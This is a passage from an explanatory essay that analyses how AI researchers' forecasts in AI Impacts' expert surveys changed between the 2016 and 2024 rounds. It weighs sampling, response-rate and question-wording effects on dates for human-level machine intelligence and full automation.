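In 2019 the panel's forecast date was 16 years later than that of the newly contacted researchers. In 2016 the panel's date was already four years later than the full sample's, so part of the gap may be due to who was in the panel. The rest could be due to the different definitions, the new respondents' views or chance.

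The 2022 team set up a larger panel by contacting everyone who had completed either of the earlier surveys. According to AI Impacts, these people received the questions they had answered before, instead of a new random selection, along with some questions from the 2019 survey. With a new random selection, few people would have received the same milestones twice, since each person saw only four of 32. AI Impacts' page about the 2022 round describes the panel's design but gives no results from it.

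### From 2016 to 2022: eight years shorter, two years sooner

The main 2022 sample is the best match for 2016. The team used the same two conferences and almost identical questions, and it pooled the HLMI answers in the same way. The response rate was 17%, a few points lower. The time to a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years to 37, which sounds like a substantial change. But six years had passed, so the date moved only from 2061 to 2059:

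$$(2016 + 45) - (2022 + 37) = 2.$$

Even that two-year shift is uncertain. When Grace and colleagues later reanalyzed the 2022 data with small changes to their code and data cleaning, the date became 2060, which cut the shift to one year.

An unchanged date doesn't quite mean an unchanged opinion, because the respondents of 2022 knew that HLMI hadn't arrived in the meantime. Let $F(t)$ be the chance that the 2016 forecast gave to HLMI arriving within $t$ years. A single forecaster who held that view, and had since learned only that HLMI did not arrive in the first six years, should now put the 50% point at the $t$ for which

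$$F(t) = \frac{1 + F(6)}{2}.$$

A gamma curve through the survey's 10% point at 9 years and its 50% point at 45 years gives $F(6)$ of about 6%. After six years without the event, the forecaster's new median is therefore the year in which the old curve reaches 53%, about 2065. Compared with that date, the 2022 respondents were about five or six years more optimistic than those of 2016, rather than one or two. The calculation is rough because it treats a group of people as one forecaster.

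Comparing forecasts by calendar year rather than by years from the survey makes a much bigger difference for near-term forecasts. The 2016 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, which was nine years away. The 2022 forecast gave the same chance by 2029, a later date but only seven years away.

Forecast dates for the nearest milestones almost had to move later, because respondents in 2022 could not forecast a date before 2022. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI an even chance of winning the World Series of Poker within three years, or by 2019. Zhang's team had dropped this milestone in 2019 because a program had already beaten top players, but AI Impacts kept all its old tasks, whether or not it thought AI had achieved them.

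This probably contributes to a surprising result in the journal version of the paper on the later rounds. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 milestones had moved later than their 2016 dates and only 3 had moved earlier, although HLMI had also moved earlier. For short forecasts, the number of years people expect to wait is a better measure of their optimism than the date, so the later dates don't necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic about particular tasks.

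The largest change between 2016 and 2022 was in opinions on safety research. The share who wanted society to prioritize it more rose from 49% of 167 respondents to 69% of 263. (The 2017 paper gives 48% for 2016.) The margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Nonresponse could explain all of it only if the response rate among people who wanted safety research prioritized more, relative to everyone else's, was 2.3 times as high in 2022 as in 2016. That would be a large change between two surveys with similarly vague invitations. But this comparison can't show whether individual researchers changed their minds or new researchers brought different views.

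### The new venues in 2023

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 92% of them, and had 18,459 working addresses after removing those that bounced. The new venues brought in a wider range of AI specialties and helped produce nearly four times as many respondents as in 2022.

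The team also changed its fieldwork. It offered everyone $50, whereas the 2016 team had offered a one-in-ten chance of $250. It also announced the survey in advance, sent most people four reminders and closed it within two weeks of the first invitations. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had each stayed open for more than seven weeks. Higher pay and a shorter deadline could change the mix of respondents, for example by including fewer people who were traveling or slow to answer email.

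The 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues report that the difference between the rounds was significant among people who received the fixed-probabilities wording (*p* = 0.0001). Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the test can't show whether the new venues caused the difference.

To address this, the team looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. This is the right comparison because it restores the 2016 rule for choosing people. Grace and colleagues write that, "where we checked", this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The claim covers only what they checked, and similar opinions could still differ by a few years.

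The two groups would have to differ greatly for the new venues to explain the whole 13-year change. If the 2023 list had about 8,500 NeurIPS and ICML authors, as the 2022 numbers suggest, they made up nearly half of it. Suppose they supplied half the answers and still put the 50% point at 2060, or 37 years away. Using simplified gamma curves with $k = 2$, the authors from the new venues would have to put it only about 16 years away to bring the combined forecast down to 24 years. Groups with forecasts that far apart would not be very similar. If the new group's date was only four years earlier than the old group's, the difference would account for about two of the 13 years.

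The new venues could also have changed the mix of countries. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others. If the new venues had raised their share by 10 percentage points, an average date would have moved about one year earlier. Most of the 13-year shift therefore probably reflects different opinions among the kind of researchers surveyed in earlier rounds.

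The forecasts shifted between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, within about 15 months, which limits how much the membership of the field could have changed. A period effect is still possible, as it was after AlphaGo's match, because the 2022 survey closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the 2023 survey followed a year of intense publicity about AI. Many researchers publish every year, so some people probably answered both rounds. Comparing each person's forecasts from the two rounds would show whether they had changed their minds, but not whether the change would last.

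### The 2024 round

AI Impacts collected the fourth round's answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. It then removed the answers from people it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of the total, which left 1,580 to analyze but kept the sample closer to the one from 2023.

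The 50% date for HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042. Added venues don't affect this comparison, but the response rate had fallen by a third. A change in who responds could also more easily produce a five-year shift than a 13-year one.

The rule for choosing people stayed the same, but it may have started to select a different population. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, their declining share of the list would make the forecast later and hide part of any shift toward earlier dates.

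The choice of summary statistic can exaggerate a change between rounds. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small change in the mix of answers can move the median from one common answer to the next.

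### What the team kept and what it changed

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of the 2023 questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The team kept the definitions of HLMI and full automation, the two wordings for questions about dates, and the random division of questions among respondents. It slightly edited some milestones to keep them accurate.

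Most other changes were additions. In 2022, for example, the team added questions about human extinction to find out what people meant when they gave a probability for an "extremely bad" outcome. The team kept the original question, so answers to it remained comparable. But new questions can affect answers to old ones. In 2023, half of the respondents considered risks such as misinformation and inequality before they judged AI's long-run impact, which no respondents had done in 2016.

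In 2023, the team tested an update to its question on the priority of safety research by randomly giving some respondents the old version and others a version with an extra example about bias in AI systems. The answers did not differ significantly, so the team combined them. Testing both versions in the same round makes comparisons over time more reliable, because any effect of the new wording would appear as a difference between the two groups.

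AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it kept all the wordings because answers in earlier rounds had depended on them. The answers still differed in 2023, when respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and those given the fixed-years wording put it 34 years away. Switching from one wording to the other between rounds could have created or hidden a shift larger than the one between 2022 and 2023.

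The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor also appeared in every round by AI Impacts.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Only 97 people answered the full automation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of that movement may be due to chance.

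The third method, which estimates a date from progress in a respondent's own subfield, gave a less predictable result. Robin Hanson had got much later dates from it than from direct questions, but in 2023 it gave a median of 19 years, shorter than the 24 years for HLMI, according to Grace and colleagues.

The wording effects found in 2016 appeared again in later rounds, which is good evidence that they reflect how researchers answer these questions rather than chance. But repetition can't show which wording gives better forecasts. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms more on carpet than on tile, the floor affects the reading, but more weighings on both floors won't show a person's true weight.
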